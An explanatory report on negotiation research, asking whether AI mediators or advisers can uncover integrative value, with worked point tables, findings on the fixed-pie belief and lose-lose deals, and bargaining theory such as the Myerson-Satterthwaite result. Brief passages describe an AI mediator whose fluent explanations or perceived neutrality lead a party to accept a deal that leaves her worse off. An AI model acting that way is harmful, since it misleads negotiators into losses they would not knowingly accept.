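# Can AI assistance reliably reveal hidden integrative value in human negotiations?

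## What is hidden value in a negotiation, and how is it measured?

In a negotiation, two or more parties try to agree on something none of them can settle alone, such as the terms of a sale, a wage agreement or a divorce. Most negotiations cover several issues, and the parties seldom care about every issue equally. That leaves room for deals that are better for both sides than an even split of every issue. Researchers call this room integrative potential. It stays hidden when the parties settle without finding it, which happens easily because each side has only a vague idea of the other's priorities, and sometimes of its own.

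Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, offer a new way to look for this value. A model can be a neutral mediator, an adviser that recommends moves to one party, a coach that comments on that party's own plan, or a delegate that negotiates in the party's place. After the parties have agreed, it can also propose a post-settlement settlement, a revised deal that replaces the first only if both sides accept it. Judging whether any of this works requires knowing what the missing value consists of and how to tell that it was there.

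### Dividing value and creating it

The idea goes back to Mary Parker Follett, an American social reformer who lectured to business managers in the 1920s. In *Constructive Conflict* (1925), she named three ways of dealing with a conflict: domination, where one side wins; compromise, where each side gives something up; and integration, where the parties find a solution that satisfies both their desires. She gave the example of a small room in the Harvard library, where another reader wanted the window open and she wanted it shut. They opened a window in the next room, where no one was sitting. This suited them both because he only wanted more air and she only wanted to keep the north wind off herself. A compromise, such as leaving the window half open, would have left her in the draught.

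Follett did not think every conflict had such a solution. *A Labor Theory of Negotiation* (Cohen, 2020) quotes her counterexamples: two men who want to marry the same woman, and two sons who both want the old family home.

Forty years later, Richard Walton and Robert McKersie gave the distinction the names most researchers now use. According to Walsh's *A classic negotiation framework, still applicable after 50 years*, they based their book *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965) on a close reading of transcripts from talks between unions and companies. In distributive bargaining, one side's gain is the other's loss, while in integrative bargaining the parties look for ways to enlarge the total. Cohen explains that Walton and McKersie tied distributive bargaining to "issues", agenda items with a fixed total value, and integrative bargaining to "problems", whose total value depends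 on how the parties settle them.

Real negotiations mix integrative and distributive bargaining. *From the Negotiating Arena to Conflict Management* (Lipsky, Seeber and Avgar, 2015) points out that Walton and McKersie described a spectrum on which negotiators must keep deciding how far to lean each way. Later users of the terms turned it into a choice between a good method and a bad one. According to *Problems with Teaching “Integrative” Negotiation*, the law professor Andrea Schneider objects to the labels because they confuse general approaches to negotiating with particular tasks within it. *Integrative Negotiation* (Chang, Hwang and Krasa, 2024) models a first stage in which the parties express their priorities and gather information to increase the surplus, followed by a stage of classical bargaining over it. It finds a complex interplay between the two stages.

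### Where joint gains come from

A joint gain is an increase in the parties' combined value from one deal to another. One source is logrolling, in which each side gives way on issues that matter less to it in return for gains on issues that matter more. Another is a compatible issue, on which both sides want the same outcome, whether or not they know it. A third is an added term, an option outside the original dispute, such as Follett's second window.

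Parties can also gain by betting on their differing forecasts. Suppose the seller of a machine thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of running for a year without a breakdown, and the buyer thinks the chance is 40 per cent. The buyer promises a $10,000 bonus if the machine does run for the year, and the seller cuts the price by $6,000 in return. The seller expects the bonus to bring in $8,000 on average, and the buyer expects it to cost $4,000, so after the price cut each expects to gain $2,000 when they sign. A year later one of them will have lost money on the clause, so whether both are better off depends on when the gain is measured.

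David Lax and James Sebenius gave a longer list of sources of joint value in *The Manager as Negotiator* (1986). According to Cohen, the list also includes differences in the parties' attitudes to risk, in how soon they want returns and in what each can produce, as well as shared interests and economies of scale. Most of these sources are differences between the parties. Two people who want the same things in the same proportions, like the two sons and the family home, have little to trade.

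### A worked example

A buyer and a seller are negotiating four issues in the sale of a machine. They want opposite delivery dates, payment terms and prices, but both prefer the same handover location. The table shows the most points each side can earn on each issue. Points are linear, so an outcome halfway between the extremes gives each side half of its maximum.

| Issue | Buyer's maximum | Seller's maximum | Even split: buyer / seller | Trade: buyer / seller |
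|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery date (opposed) | 40 | 16 | 20 / 8 | 40 / 0 |
| Payment terms (opposed) | 16 | 40 | 8 / 20 | 0 / 40 |
| Price (opposed) | 32 | 32 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| Location (same wish) | 12 | 12 | 6 / 6 | 12 / 12 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 50 / 50 | 68 / 68 |

Splitting every issue down the middle looks fair and gives each side 50 points. If the seller concedes the delivery date, the buyer concedes the payment terms, and they choose the location both want, each side gets 68. Of the 18 extra points, 12 come from trading concessions on delivery and payment. The two sides want opposite things on each of those issues, so this gain appears only when they settle both together. The other 6 points come from the location. A negotiator who holds the fixed-pie belief, the assumption that whatever one side gains the other must lose, has no reason to look for either gain.

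The move from 50 each to 68 each is a Pareto improvement, meaning a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off. A joint gain, which is any rise in the combined total, can still leave one party worse off. If the seller instead starts from the even split and concedes the delivery date entirely, with nothing in return, the buyer rises to 70 and the seller falls to 42. The combined total rises from 100 to 112, but the seller loses 8 points. If the parties then shift 14 points' worth of price towards the seller, each ends with 56, which is a Pareto improvement over the even split. In this example, a change in price only transfers points between the parties.

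The Pareto frontier is the set of deals that leave no room for a Pareto improvement, meaning that the parties cannot change them to help one without hurting the other. Here, one end of the frontier is the deal that puts the location where both want it and gives the buyer everything else, for 100 points to the buyer and 12 to the seller. The rest of the line follows as the buyer makes concessions, starting with the smallest loss. If the buyer concedes the payment terms, the buyer loses 16 points and the seller gains 40, which leads to 84 and 52. Conceding the price then moves 32 points from the buyer to the seller, which leads to 52 and 84. Delivery comes last, because the buyer loses 40 points and the seller gains only 16, and the line ends at 12 and 100. No deal on this line can be improved for one party without hurting the other, including the two lopsided deals at its ends.

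Each side also has a walk-away value, which is what it gets if there is no deal, and it should refuse anything worth less. Suppose another customer would give the seller the equivalent of 60 points. The seller should then refuse the even split but can still accept the trade at 68, so whether the machine is sold depends on finding the hidden value. If both sides instead have alternatives worth 70, the right advice is to make no deal, because no deal in the table yields more than 136 points in total and so none can give both sides 70.

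### What the common measures miss

Experimenters usually score a negotiation by its joint points, by those points as a share of the maximum, or by the deal's distance from the frontier. The next table shows all three scores for five deals from the example. Distance here is the number of points each side could still gain if both gained the same amount.

| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Joint points | Share of maximum | Equal gain still open |
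|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even split of every issue | 50 | 50 | 100 | 74% | 18 each |
| Buyer wins delivery, rest split | 70 | 42 | 112 | 82% | 12 each |
| Same, with price moved to the seller | 56 | 56 | 112 | 82% | 12 each |
| Trade and shared location | 68 | 68 | 136 | 100% | 0 |
| Buyer wins all four issues | 100 | 12 | 112 | 82% | 0 |

Joint points don't show who gets what. Three quite different deals score 112. In one of them, each side could still gain 12 points. In another, the buyer has taken nearly everything, and no other deal would make both sides better off. Adding points across people also assumes that a buyer's point and a seller's point are worth the same. Doubling all the seller's points would not change what the seller prefers, but the deal with the highest total would then have to give the seller everything on price. Walton and McKersie called such comparisons between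 people "difficult but essential", in a passage that Cohen quotes. The test for a Pareto improvement avoids them because it compares each party's points in one deal only with that party's own points in another.

The share of the maximum has the same faults, and its lowest possible value is not zero. A pair that reached the worst joint outcome on delivery, payment terms and location would still score 64 points between them, or 47 per cent of the maximum. This makes shares from different exercises hard to compare. Scenarios also differ in how much integrative potential they offer, and a meta-analysis by Hossiep et al. (2020), which statistically pooled many experiments, found that negotiators realised more of that potential when there was more of it available. A tool that reaches 90 per cent in a scenario with high potential may therefore be no better than one that reaches 80 per cent in a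 scenario with low potential.

Distance from the frontier identifies waste, but the amount depends on the direction in which it is measured. From the even split, both sides could gain 18 points, or the buyer alone could gain almost 35 while the seller stayed at 50. Clyman (1995), in *Measures of Joint Performance in Dyadic Mixed-Motive Negotiations*, argues that for every possible measure of joint performance, there are negotiations in which using it amounts to favouring some divisions of the resources over others. The practical remedy is to report each party's result alongside any total.

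None of these scores measures how the negotiators feel. Researchers measure this with ratings of subjective value, which covers feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship. Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006) built the standard questionnaire, the Subjective Value Inventory, in *What do people value when they negotiate?* They first asked 103 students, townspeople and professional negotiators what had mattered to them in their own recent negotiations. Half listed nothing about the objective terms of the deal. Fifteen negotiation specialists then sorted the answers into groups, and the four kinds of feeling came from these groupings. The inventory has four questions on each kind, answered on a scale from 1 to 7.

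Curhan and colleagues tested the inventory on 104 business students who had negotiated a fictional sale of recycling equipment, an exercise with opposed, tradable and compatible issues much like the four above. Students' points, relative to others in the same role, correlated only 0.25 with their feelings about the outcome (1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship). The correlation with the inventory as a whole was 0.12, too weak to distinguish from chance. Satisfaction is thus poor evidence that a deal was good. The same researchers also cite experiments in which negotiators who concentrated on ambitious targets won more but were less pleased.

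The ratings are still useful because the points from a single deal don't measure how it affects later dealings. When the students chose teammates afterwards for an exercise that counted towards their grade, high subjective value predicted that they would ask for their old counterpart, and points did not. Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010), in *The objective value of subjective value*, then studied pairs of successive negotiations. People who felt better about the first negotiation got better results in the second, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for the economic results of the first.

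### Assigned payoffs and real preferences

All the arithmetic so far depends on the first table. In an experiment, the researcher writes such a table and gives each participant only their own side's payoffs. Because the payoffs are assigned, the researcher can score a deal exactly and calculate how much better it could have been. Assigning them also removes a large part of the problem, because participants can read their priorities off a sheet.

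Negotiators outside the laboratory have no score sheet listing what each outcome is worth to each party. A seller may know what a contract is worth in dollars but, as Curhan and colleagues observe, will rarely know the best deal the other side would have accepted. Anyone looking for a trade must first learn what each party wants, and how strongly, through questions, ratings or conversation. This is called preference elicitation. The answers may mislead. Follett described a wage dispute in Massachusetts in which the lowest-paid women earned about $8 or $9 a week and their representatives demanded $22.40. The figure was too high for anyone to take seriously, so the employers learned nothing about what the women thought they ought to have. Follett added that people sometimes conceal the motive behind a demand and are sometimes unaware of it themselves.

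Negotiators may not have settled preferences to uncover. Follett held that people revalue their interests as they act and as they confront those of others. Walton and McKersie's model instead takes the parties' values as given before the talks begin, which Cohen treats as a main difference between the two views. Taking values as given made a mathematical treatment of negotiation possible, but Follett's view seems closer to the position of someone who has never had to decide how many weeks of delay a better payment schedule is worth, and whose answer may change after talking it over. An AI system that asks such a person for exact weights can compute an optimal trade from the answers, but the trade will be only as reliable as those answers. Success with assigned payoffs is evidence that a system can find a trade once the priorities are known or honestly stated, but much weaker evidence that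 it can draw out priorities that their owner has never put into words.

### What "reliably reveal" would require

To reveal hidden value reliably, an assistant must find it in most of the negotiations where it exists, including ones unlike those its makers tested it on. Finding only some of the value is still useful. Moving the machine deal from 50 points each to 56 improves the outcome for both sides, although each could still gain another 12.

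An AI assistant must also avoid reporting hidden value where there is none. A system that told every pair of negotiators that a better deal existed for both would never miss a hidden gain, but it would be useless to two parties who were haggling over price alone or whose alternatives were each worth 70. Studies can detect this fault only if they include scenarios without integrative potential.

Finally, the assistance must leave no party worse off than under the existing deal or, if there is none, than walking away. A rise in joint points does not by itself meet this condition, and an AI that misreads the parties' priorities can propose a trade that leaves both worse off. Consent does not show that the condition is met either, because people can agree to a text or a deal that reflects neither shared preferences nor real gains. This is best described as apparent consensus. For example, a seller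 who moves from 50 points to 42 because a fluent explanation made the new terms sound fair is worse off, even if she is satisfied with the deal.

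## Why do negotiators miss gains that both could have had?

Psychologists have studied this question in the laboratory since the 1970s. Their experiments assign the payoffs, as in the machine sale, so researchers can compare each negotiator's beliefs about the other side with the truth.

### Finding out what the other side wants

In 1975 the psychologists Dean Pruitt and Steven Lewis published an experiment in which pairs bargained over three issues. Yao, Brett and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-issue offers strategy and joint gains in negotiations*, describe two ways to reach joint gains that emerged from the experiment. One is for the negotiators to tell each other what matters to them, which takes some trust. Pruitt and Lewis concluded that a typical bargainer must receive a minimum amount of information before seeing which trade would work.

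The other route needs less openness. A negotiator proposes one package after another, all worth about the same to her, and lowers her target only when the other side has rejected them all. A seller of the machine who was aiming for 70 points would try several deals worth 70 before offering any worth 65. Pruitt later reported that some pairs reached joint gains this way without understanding each other's priorities.

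Later work supports the value of talking about priorities. *Social Motives in Negotiation* compared pairs of cooperative people, pairs of self-interested people and mixed pairs in a simulated job negotiation. In all three groups, pairs with high joint gains shared more information about their priorities and argued less. It is uncertain whether this caused the gains, since two people who get on well may talk more freely and also work harder on the deal.

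Some negotiators hide their priorities for fear that the other side will exploit them. Many others see no reason to ask about the other side's priorities.

### The fixed-pie belief

Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, ran two studies of what negotiators think the other side wants. Most negotiators went in expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Many learned otherwise as they talked, mostly in the first few minutes. Those who learned this early earned more than those who learned it late.

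The evidence that negotiators hold this belief comes from several kinds of measurement. *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation* (1990), a companion paper by the same researchers, used numerical estimates, rating scales and the comments of negotiators who thought aloud as they bargained. The comments are important because the numbers alone are ambiguous. A negotiator who has no idea what an outcome is worth to the other side, but has to give a figure, may just reverse her own figures. Spontaneous remarks that the other side must want the opposite are harder to explain that way.

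The machine sale shows why the belief is so damaging. A seller who holds it assumes that the buyer has the same number of points at stake on each issue as she does (16 on delivery, 40 on payment, 32 on price and 12 on location) and wants the opposite on all four. If that were true, every possible deal would give the two of them 100 points in total, so splitting every issue down the middle seems to her as good as any other deal.

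Negotiators who start with this mistake can still do well. Thompson and Hastie concluded that the outcome depends on whether negotiators correct the mistake early, and they identified six differences in how biased and accurate negotiators were thinking after five minutes. They did not show that learning early caused the higher payoffs, because skilled negotiators may simply be better at both learning and bargaining. But if it did, help in the first few minutes should be more useful than the same help an hour later.

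### Wanting the same thing without noticing

Thompson and Hastie found that negotiators who assumed a fixed pie were no more likely than others to miss a compatible issue. In the machine sale, a pair who saw that they wanted the same location but never traded delivery for payment would get 56 points each. A pair who made the trade but split the difference on location would get 62 each, and a pair who avoided both errors would get 68 each.

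Missing a compatible issue is the more surprising failure, since neither side has to give anything up. In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) describes a company that wants to train its employees to do more kinds of work, and employees who want the same training because it makes their jobs more secure. An employee who assumes that management will resist may ask for less training than both sides want. Bazerman also describes an eight-issue simulation that Leigh Thompson designed with two fully compatible issues. On at least one of these, 39 per cent of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred. Those who did agree on it often believed that they had beaten the other side.

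Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, pooled 32 experiments to see how often negotiators reach "lose-lose" agreements, which are worse for both parties than another readily available agreement because they fail to exploit a shared interest. Yang and Nyarko (2026), who review this literature in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, report that the parties missed an outcome they both preferred in about one agreement in five. This fits Thompson's simulation quite well, since a 39 per cent chance of missing at least one of its two compatible issues would mean a 22 per cent chance of missing each, if the pairs' failures on the two were independent.

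This is the clearest evidence that negotiators miss available gains, because both parties did worse by their own score sheets. Thompson and Hrebec note that people sometimes settle for the worse outcome even when they realise that their interests are compatible, so an assistant that only pointed out the shared interest would not prevent every such loss.

### The difficulty of the search

Trades across issues are harder to find than compatible issues. One honest question can show that both sides want the same handover location. To see that the seller should give way on delivery and the buyer on payment, someone has to compare both issues from both sides' points of view. The number of possible deals also grows quickly, from 125 for three issues with five possible outcomes each to almost two million for nine such issues. Yang and Nyarko cite *Getting to best* (Hyder, Prietula and Weingart, 2000)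 and Pruitt and Lewis for the view that this search can be too complex for most negotiators.

Transcripts show how negotiators avoid trading one issue for another. *Playing it safe* (Schauer, Majer and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an exchange about an issue with lettered options. One side wanted option E and offered to move to D, and the other, who had wanted B, suggested C as a compromise. Neither mentioned any other issue. In another negotiation from the same paper, one person insisted on E for one issue, and the other agreed in return for option A on a second. Making this trade took no longer than the first pair's haggling.

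More issues give negotiators more possible trades, but also more to keep track of. *Expanding the pie or spoiling the cake?* (Warsitzka, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 38,063 negotiations and found that the number of issues made no difference to the quality of deals up to three issues, but quality declined with more than three. An earlier analysis of 22,914 negotiations, *On Solving Puzzles with Numerous Pieces* (Warsitzka, 2020), put the turning point at five issues, beyond which each issue lowered joint profit by about 2.3 percentage points of the maximum. Both analyses found a decline, but where it begins is less certain.

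Scenarios with many issues may differ from simpler ones in other ways, so experiments are needed to find the cause. *How cognitive issue bracketing affects interdependent decision-making in negotiations* (2022) reports four experiments with 815 participants in total. People who faced more issues divided them into many small groups and dealt with each group separately, which often split up issues they could have traded against each other. Warsitzka describes how the disadvantage of having more issues disappeared when the researchers controlled whether the tradable issues fell in the same group. So the negotiators could make the trade when they considered the right issues together.

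This kind of failure is the most obvious opening for a computer, which, given accurate priorities, can compare two million deals without grouping them.

Warsitzka's data also give a rough measure of how well people do overall. Across 217 studies, negotiators who reached a deal got 85 per cent of the maximum joint profit on average. But an even split of every issue in the machine sale already yields 74 per cent. There, 85 per cent would mean 116 points between the two parties, or 16 of the 36 they could gain over the even split. The average also leaves out negotiations that ended without a deal, which lost any value a deal could have created.

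### Motives, anger and who made the offer

*Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (De Dreu, Weingart and Kwon, 2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, found that negotiators who cared about both sides' results reached higher joint outcomes than selfish ones, but not if they gave way easily. When they were reluctant to give way, or when the study left their reluctance unknown, they also argued less and solved more problems.

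A likely reason is that two considerate people who dislike friction will settle on the first deal that seems fair. In the machine sale, that deal gives them 50 points each, and they may part on good terms without discovering the other 18. Negotiators who are firm about their own goals keep searching. The size of these effects varied with how researchers recruited participants, whether a study had been published, and how it treated pairs who reached no deal, so the pattern is better established than any single number.

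Angry negotiators judged the other side's interests less accurately and achieved lower joint gains in a 1997 study by Keith Allred and his co-authors, which Bazerman, Curhan and colleagues (2000) review in *Negotiation*. Other experiments in the review found that good moods helped people find trades. The reviewers warn that the emotions researchers can ethically provoke in a laboratory are mild and may differ in kind from those in a real dispute. Someone in a bitter divorce is probably a worse judge of what the other side wants than an irritated student, but these experiments cannot show by how much.

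Even a good offer can fail because of who makes it. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger asked two groups of people to assess the same proposal for reducing nuclear arms. They told one group, correctly, that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and led the other to believe that it came from President Reagan. Bazerman reports that 56 per cent of those who thought the proposal was Gorbachev's said it strongly favoured the Soviet Union, while 28 per cent said it favoured both sides equally. Among those who thought it was Reagan's, 27 per cent said it strongly favoured the Soviet Union and 45 per cent said it favoured both sides equally.

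Psychologists call this reactive devaluation. Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*, point out that talks fail if neither side makes concessions, but each concession loses value in the other side's eyes as soon as it is made. Some of the suspicion is reasonable. A person who cannot judge the details of an arms treaty may sensibly assume that Gorbachev would not propose something bad for his own country. The mistake is to conclude that the treaty must therefore be bad for America, which is the fixed-pie belief again.

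Yang and Nyarko cite the same research for the finding that people judge terms more favourably when they come from a neutral third party. An AI mediator could therefore help people accept a good deal that they would otherwise distrust without good reason. It could equally lead them to accept a bad deal, because the source of an offer doesn't change what it is worth to them.

### What helps without AI

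Negotiators already have several ways to find missed value, and AI assistance should be compared with these as well as with unaided negotiation. The simplest is to ask the other side more questions, as Bazerman advises. Where trust is low, he also advises negotiators to reveal a little about the trades they would accept, because people often reciprocate.

Bringing a colleague also helps. Thompson, Peterson and Brodt (1996), in *Team negotiation*, found that joint profit rose when at least one side was a team. The negotiators exchanged more information, judged each other's interests more accurately, and found more trades and compatible issues. Private meetings between teammates did not increase the advantage, and teams of friends did worse than other teams. An AI adviser may bring some of the same benefits just by being a second participant, so a fair test would compare it with a human adviser.

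Experience makes only a small difference. In Warsitzka's analysis, negotiators who had taken a course or practised on earlier tasks got about 2.4 percentage points more of the maximum joint profit than novices.

Much of the other advice is about putting several issues into one offer. In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had groups of three negotiate three issues, either one at a time or as a package. The groups that took the issues one at a time were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements, and they did worst when a majority could decide. But a year earlier, in *Group negotiation*, Thompson, Mannix and Bazerman (1988) had found no support for their prediction that a fixed agenda would lower group profits.

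Studies in which negotiators could choose whether to make package offers have also had mixed results. Yao and colleagues cite one in which pairs who made more package offers had lower joint gains, one in which they had higher gains, and one with no clear relationship. In their meta-analysis of the available studies, frequent package offers predicted higher joint gains, even after controlling for how much information pairs shared directly. They then studied senior managers and found that those with little trust in the other side made more package offers. The offers led to better deals mainly when negotiators considered each package as a whole and inferred what the other side cared about. The researchers found the same pattern in a final experiment that varied trust.

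Bargaining in packages can work even when people know little about each other. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler found that participants in their experiment often traded the efficient set of issues without knowing what each issue was worth to the other side, as long as they could make deals on bundles. Researchers who compare AI-assisted pairs only with unaided pairs may therefore credit the AI with an improvement that telling pairs to discuss all the issues together would also have produced.

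A negotiator can go further and make several package offers at once, all worth the same to herself. Suppose the seller of the machine makes three offers worth 60 points each to her, all with the location she prefers:

| Offer | Delivery date | Payment terms | Price | Seller's points | Buyer's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Halfway | Seller's choice | Buyer's choice | 60 | 64 |
| B | Buyer's choice | Seller's choice | Three quarters of the way to the buyer's choice | 60 | 76 |
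| C | Seller's choice | Buyer's choice | Seller's choice | 60 | 28 |

The seller sees only her own column. If the buyer prefers B to A, she learns that he would give up a quarter of the price range to get the rest of what he wants on delivery. The two concessions are equally bad for her, so she now knows which to offer. Even if the buyer rejects all three offers, she will learn something from his complaints about C. The buyer does not have to state his priorities outright.

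*Multiple equivalent simultaneous offers (MESOs) reduce the negotiator dilemma* (Leonardelli, Gu and colleagues, 2019) compares this technique with a single package offer in six experiments and concludes that it improved both economic results and relationships. According to Yao and colleagues, though, the technique had a clearer effect on anchoring, the influence of a first offer on the final terms, and its effects on joint gains were largely mixed. It may therefore help the person making the offers more than it helps the two sides together. That person must also know her own priorities well enough to construct three offers of equal value.

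### How far the laboratory results reach

Many participants in these experiments were students, which is a common criticism but not the most serious one here. Warsitzka's data include business students and working practitioners as well as undergraduates, and Yao and colleagues found that package offers benefited senior managers too.

The scenarios are a bigger problem, because their designers put the hidden value there. Warsitzka excluded tasks in which one side's gain was always the other's loss, and a negotiation without a compatible issue cannot produce a lose-lose agreement in Thompson and Hrebec's sense. Their one in five is therefore the rate of lose-lose agreements in negotiations where such an agreement was possible. If only one real negotiation in ten contained a compatible issue, the same rate would produce a lose-lose agreement in one negotiation in fifty. Bazerman believes that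 few negotiations are purely about dividing a fixed amount, and that business deals usually involve delivery, service and financing as well as price. This is plausible, but he gives no count.

Other features of the experiments probably make negotiators look better than they are. Besides knowing their own priorities, participants usually know exactly what they will get from an agreement. To check how common this certainty is, Schauer and colleagues looked through 581 experiments on integrative negotiation and another 6,608 articles. They found only four studies of how uncertain outcomes affect trading.

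In three preregistered experiments with 502 participants, some pairs negotiated over fixed sums and others over chances of larger sums with the same average value, such as a 70 per cent chance of $20. The pairs who faced uncertainty made fewer good trades and more compromises, even though the larger sums might have made it easier to see which issues mattered most to each side. This happened at different levels of risk, and even when no trade could have reduced the risk. A supplier who does not know next year's material costs is more like the pairs who faced uncertainty than those with guaranteed payoffs, and so may miss more gains than the older experiments suggest.

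None of these meta-analyses provides a figure for real contracts, and Warsitzka left out field and case studies. An actual supply agreement has no score sheet, so a researcher cannot calculate the same percentage for it, and it might also have been improved by clauses that neither company thought of. The laboratory average of 85 per cent could be too high for such agreements, because real negotiators face more issues and more uncertainty, or too low, because companies that deal with each other for years can notice what they missed and put it into the next contract.

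## Why do negotiators keep their priorities secret, and can a go-between change that?

Even negotiators who never made a mistake would miss some gains. They would know that a good trade needs information about both sides' priorities, but each would have a sound reason to hide their own.

### The disclosure dilemma

Suppose the seller of the machine tells the buyer that payment terms are worth 40 points to her and delivery only 16. The buyer now knows which trade to propose. He also knows how much she wants the payment terms, so he can pretend to want them as much as she does and give them up only in return for both the delivery date and the price. If she agrees, and they choose the location they both prefer, he gets 84 points and she gets 52. Her honesty created value, since the deal is on the frontier and gives them 36 more points in total than an even split, but the buyer gets 34 of those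 points and she gets only 2.

A central theme of Lax and Sebenius's *The Manager as Negotiator* is that the openness that helps create value also helps the other side claim it. As Yang and Nyarko put it, both sides share the gains from disclosure, but only the person who discloses risks exploitation. Both sides therefore hold back, even though both would prefer the deal that fuller disclosure would make possible.

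Negotiators can still disclose some of their priorities. Yang and Nyarko cite a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel in which people with conflicting interests can credibly convey the broad outlines of what they know but not the details. The buyer can probably believe the seller when she ranks payment above delivery, because a false ranking could lead her to trade away the term she values more. He has less reason to believe her when she says exactly how much more payment matters.

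Conflict over shares can reduce the total gain even when neither party has a secret. In the model of Chang and colleagues, two equally uninformed parties decide together how much effort to spend investigating an alternative to the status quo. If one has much more bargaining power, the other expects to receive little of any gain and loses interest in looking for it. Beyond some point, extra power makes the stronger party worse off, because it gets a larger share of a smaller total.

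### One item and one price

Economists usually study secrecy in sales of a single item, where only the price is left to settle. The two sides can't trade one issue for another, but their incentive to misrepresent is easy to see. *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (Chatterjee and Samuelson, 1983) models a sale in which the buyer and the seller each submit a sealed offer. The item is worth v to the buyer, and giving it up costs the seller c. Each knows only their own number and thinks the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the buyer's offer b is at least as high as the seller's asking price s, they trade at the halfway price, (b + s)/2. Otherwise they make no deal.

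Honest offers would capture every gain, but they are not stable. If the seller always asked exactly c, the buyer's best reply would be to offer only two-thirds of v. She would then have reason to ask for more than c. The two sides can settle into this pair of strategies:

- The buyer offers b = 2v/3 + 1/12.
- The seller asks s = 2c/3 + 1/4.

To check the buyer's side, suppose the seller follows her formula. Her asking prices are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12, a range of width 2/3, so the chance that her price falls in any small interval is 3/2 times its width. If the buyer raises his offer by a tiny amount e, he makes a few more deals, each worth v − b to him, which adds (3/2)(v − b)e on average. He also pays e/2 more in every deal that he would have made anyway, and the chance of such a deal is (3/2)(b − 1/4). At his best offer the extra gain equals the extra cost:

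v − b = (b − 1/4)/2, which gives b = 2v/3 + 1/12.

The seller reasons the same way as the buyer. The buyer's offers are spread evenly between 1/12 and 3/4, so the seller's best asking price satisfies s − c = (3/4 − s)/2, which gives s = 2c/3 + 1/4. Neither can do better by changing only their own strategy, so the two strategies form an equilibrium.

The buyer and seller trade only if his offer, 2v/3 + 1/12, is at least her asking price, 2c/3 + 1/4, so v must exceed c by at least 1/4. If the item is worth 0.6 to the buyer and 0.4 to the seller, any price in between would suit both, but he offers 0.483, she asks 0.517, and they don't reach a deal.

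In equilibrium, the parties get about 84 per cent of the average gain available. If d is the difference v − c, positive values of d occur with density 1 − d, so the average gain available is the integral of d(1 − d) from 0 to 1, which is 1/6, or 32/192. The parties miss the deals where d is between 0 and 1/4, which account for 5/192. The remaining 27/192 is 27/32 of the available gain. The missed deals make up seven in every sixteen worthwhile deals, but they are the ones with the least to gain.

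### Why a cleverer mediator cannot recover the rest

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, asked whether some better procedure could capture all the gains. They proved that none can under the following conditions:

- One seller has one indivisible item and one buyer wants it. Both are risk neutral, and the value of the item to them does not depend on how much money they have.
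- Each knows their own valuation but only the probability distribution of the other's, and the two valuations are independent.
- Every valuation within each party's range is possible, and the two ranges overlap, so a trade may or may not be worthwhile.
- Participation is voluntary, so nobody who knows their own valuation can expect to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure has an equilibrium in which the item changes hands whenever the buyer values it more, and only then.

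The proof uses the revelation principle to cover every procedure at once. Any way of bargaining, such as alternating offers, a mediator going from room to room, or a long conversation with a chatbot, could be replaced by a coordinator who asks each party in confidence for their true valuation, works out what someone with that valuation would have done in the original procedure, and carries out the result. A party would have a reason to lie to this coordinator only if they had a reason to behave differently in the original procedure, and in equilibrium neither party has such a reason. Every equilibrium of every procedure therefore has an equivalent in which both parties report honestly. If no honest scheme captures all the gains, a more intelligent mediator cannot do so by inventing another procedure.

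A coordinator can get both parties to report honestly and complete every worthwhile trade, but only with a subsidy. It could charge the buyer the seller's reported valuation and pay the seller the buyer's. Neither party's report would then affect their own price, so neither would gain by lying. But the coordinator would lose v − c, the whole gain from trade, each time they traded. In the uniform case, this loss averages 1/6 per negotiation, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no fully efficient scheme can work with a smaller subsidy. They also show that, without a subsidy, no procedure achieves higher average gains in this case than the sealed offers do, so 27/32 of the possible gain is the maximum. Parties can easily do worse. For example, if the buyer always offers 0 and the seller always asks 1, they never trade, and neither can gain by changing alone.

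Efficient trade is possible under some conditions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give an example in which the seller values the item at either 1 or 4 and the buyer values it at either 0 or 3, all equally likely. Trading at a price of 2 whenever both are willing captures every gain, because the valuations between these values never occur. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that the item's value is independent of money. They find that efficient trade is possible if people's preferences do not respond too strongly to their private information.

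A simple rule can also come close to the best possible result. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) shows that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. In the uniform case, a fixed price of 1/2 captures 24/32 of the gains, and the buyer and seller disclose only whether they accept. The best possible procedure adds only another 3/32, so a mediator for a sale like this one can add little to a sensible posted price.

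### Mediators who can only talk

The coordinator in the theorem can set the terms, but most mediators can only carry messages and make suggestions. *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) examines such mediators in international crises. In its example, a challenger demands a share of a territory, and war follows if the defender refuses. Suppose the challenger has a 40 per cent chance of winning, and war would do it damage equivalent to losing a tenth of the territory. For the defender, the damage would be equivalent to either a tenth or a half, with equal probability, and only the defender knows which.

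A defender who would lose little in a war will fight rather than keep less than 50 per cent of the territory, while one who would lose a lot will settle for 10 per cent. The challenger can safely demand 50 per cent or gamble by demanding 90. The gamble brings it 60 per cent on average, after allowing for losses from war, so it gambles, and war breaks out half the time.

A mediator who learned how much a war would hurt the defender, and told the challenger, could prevent this. But a defender who would be badly hurt by a war would then tell the mediator that it would be hurt only a little, and so keep 50 per cent instead of 10. If the mediator passed nothing on, the defender would have no reason to lie, but the challenger would learn nothing and make the same gamble.

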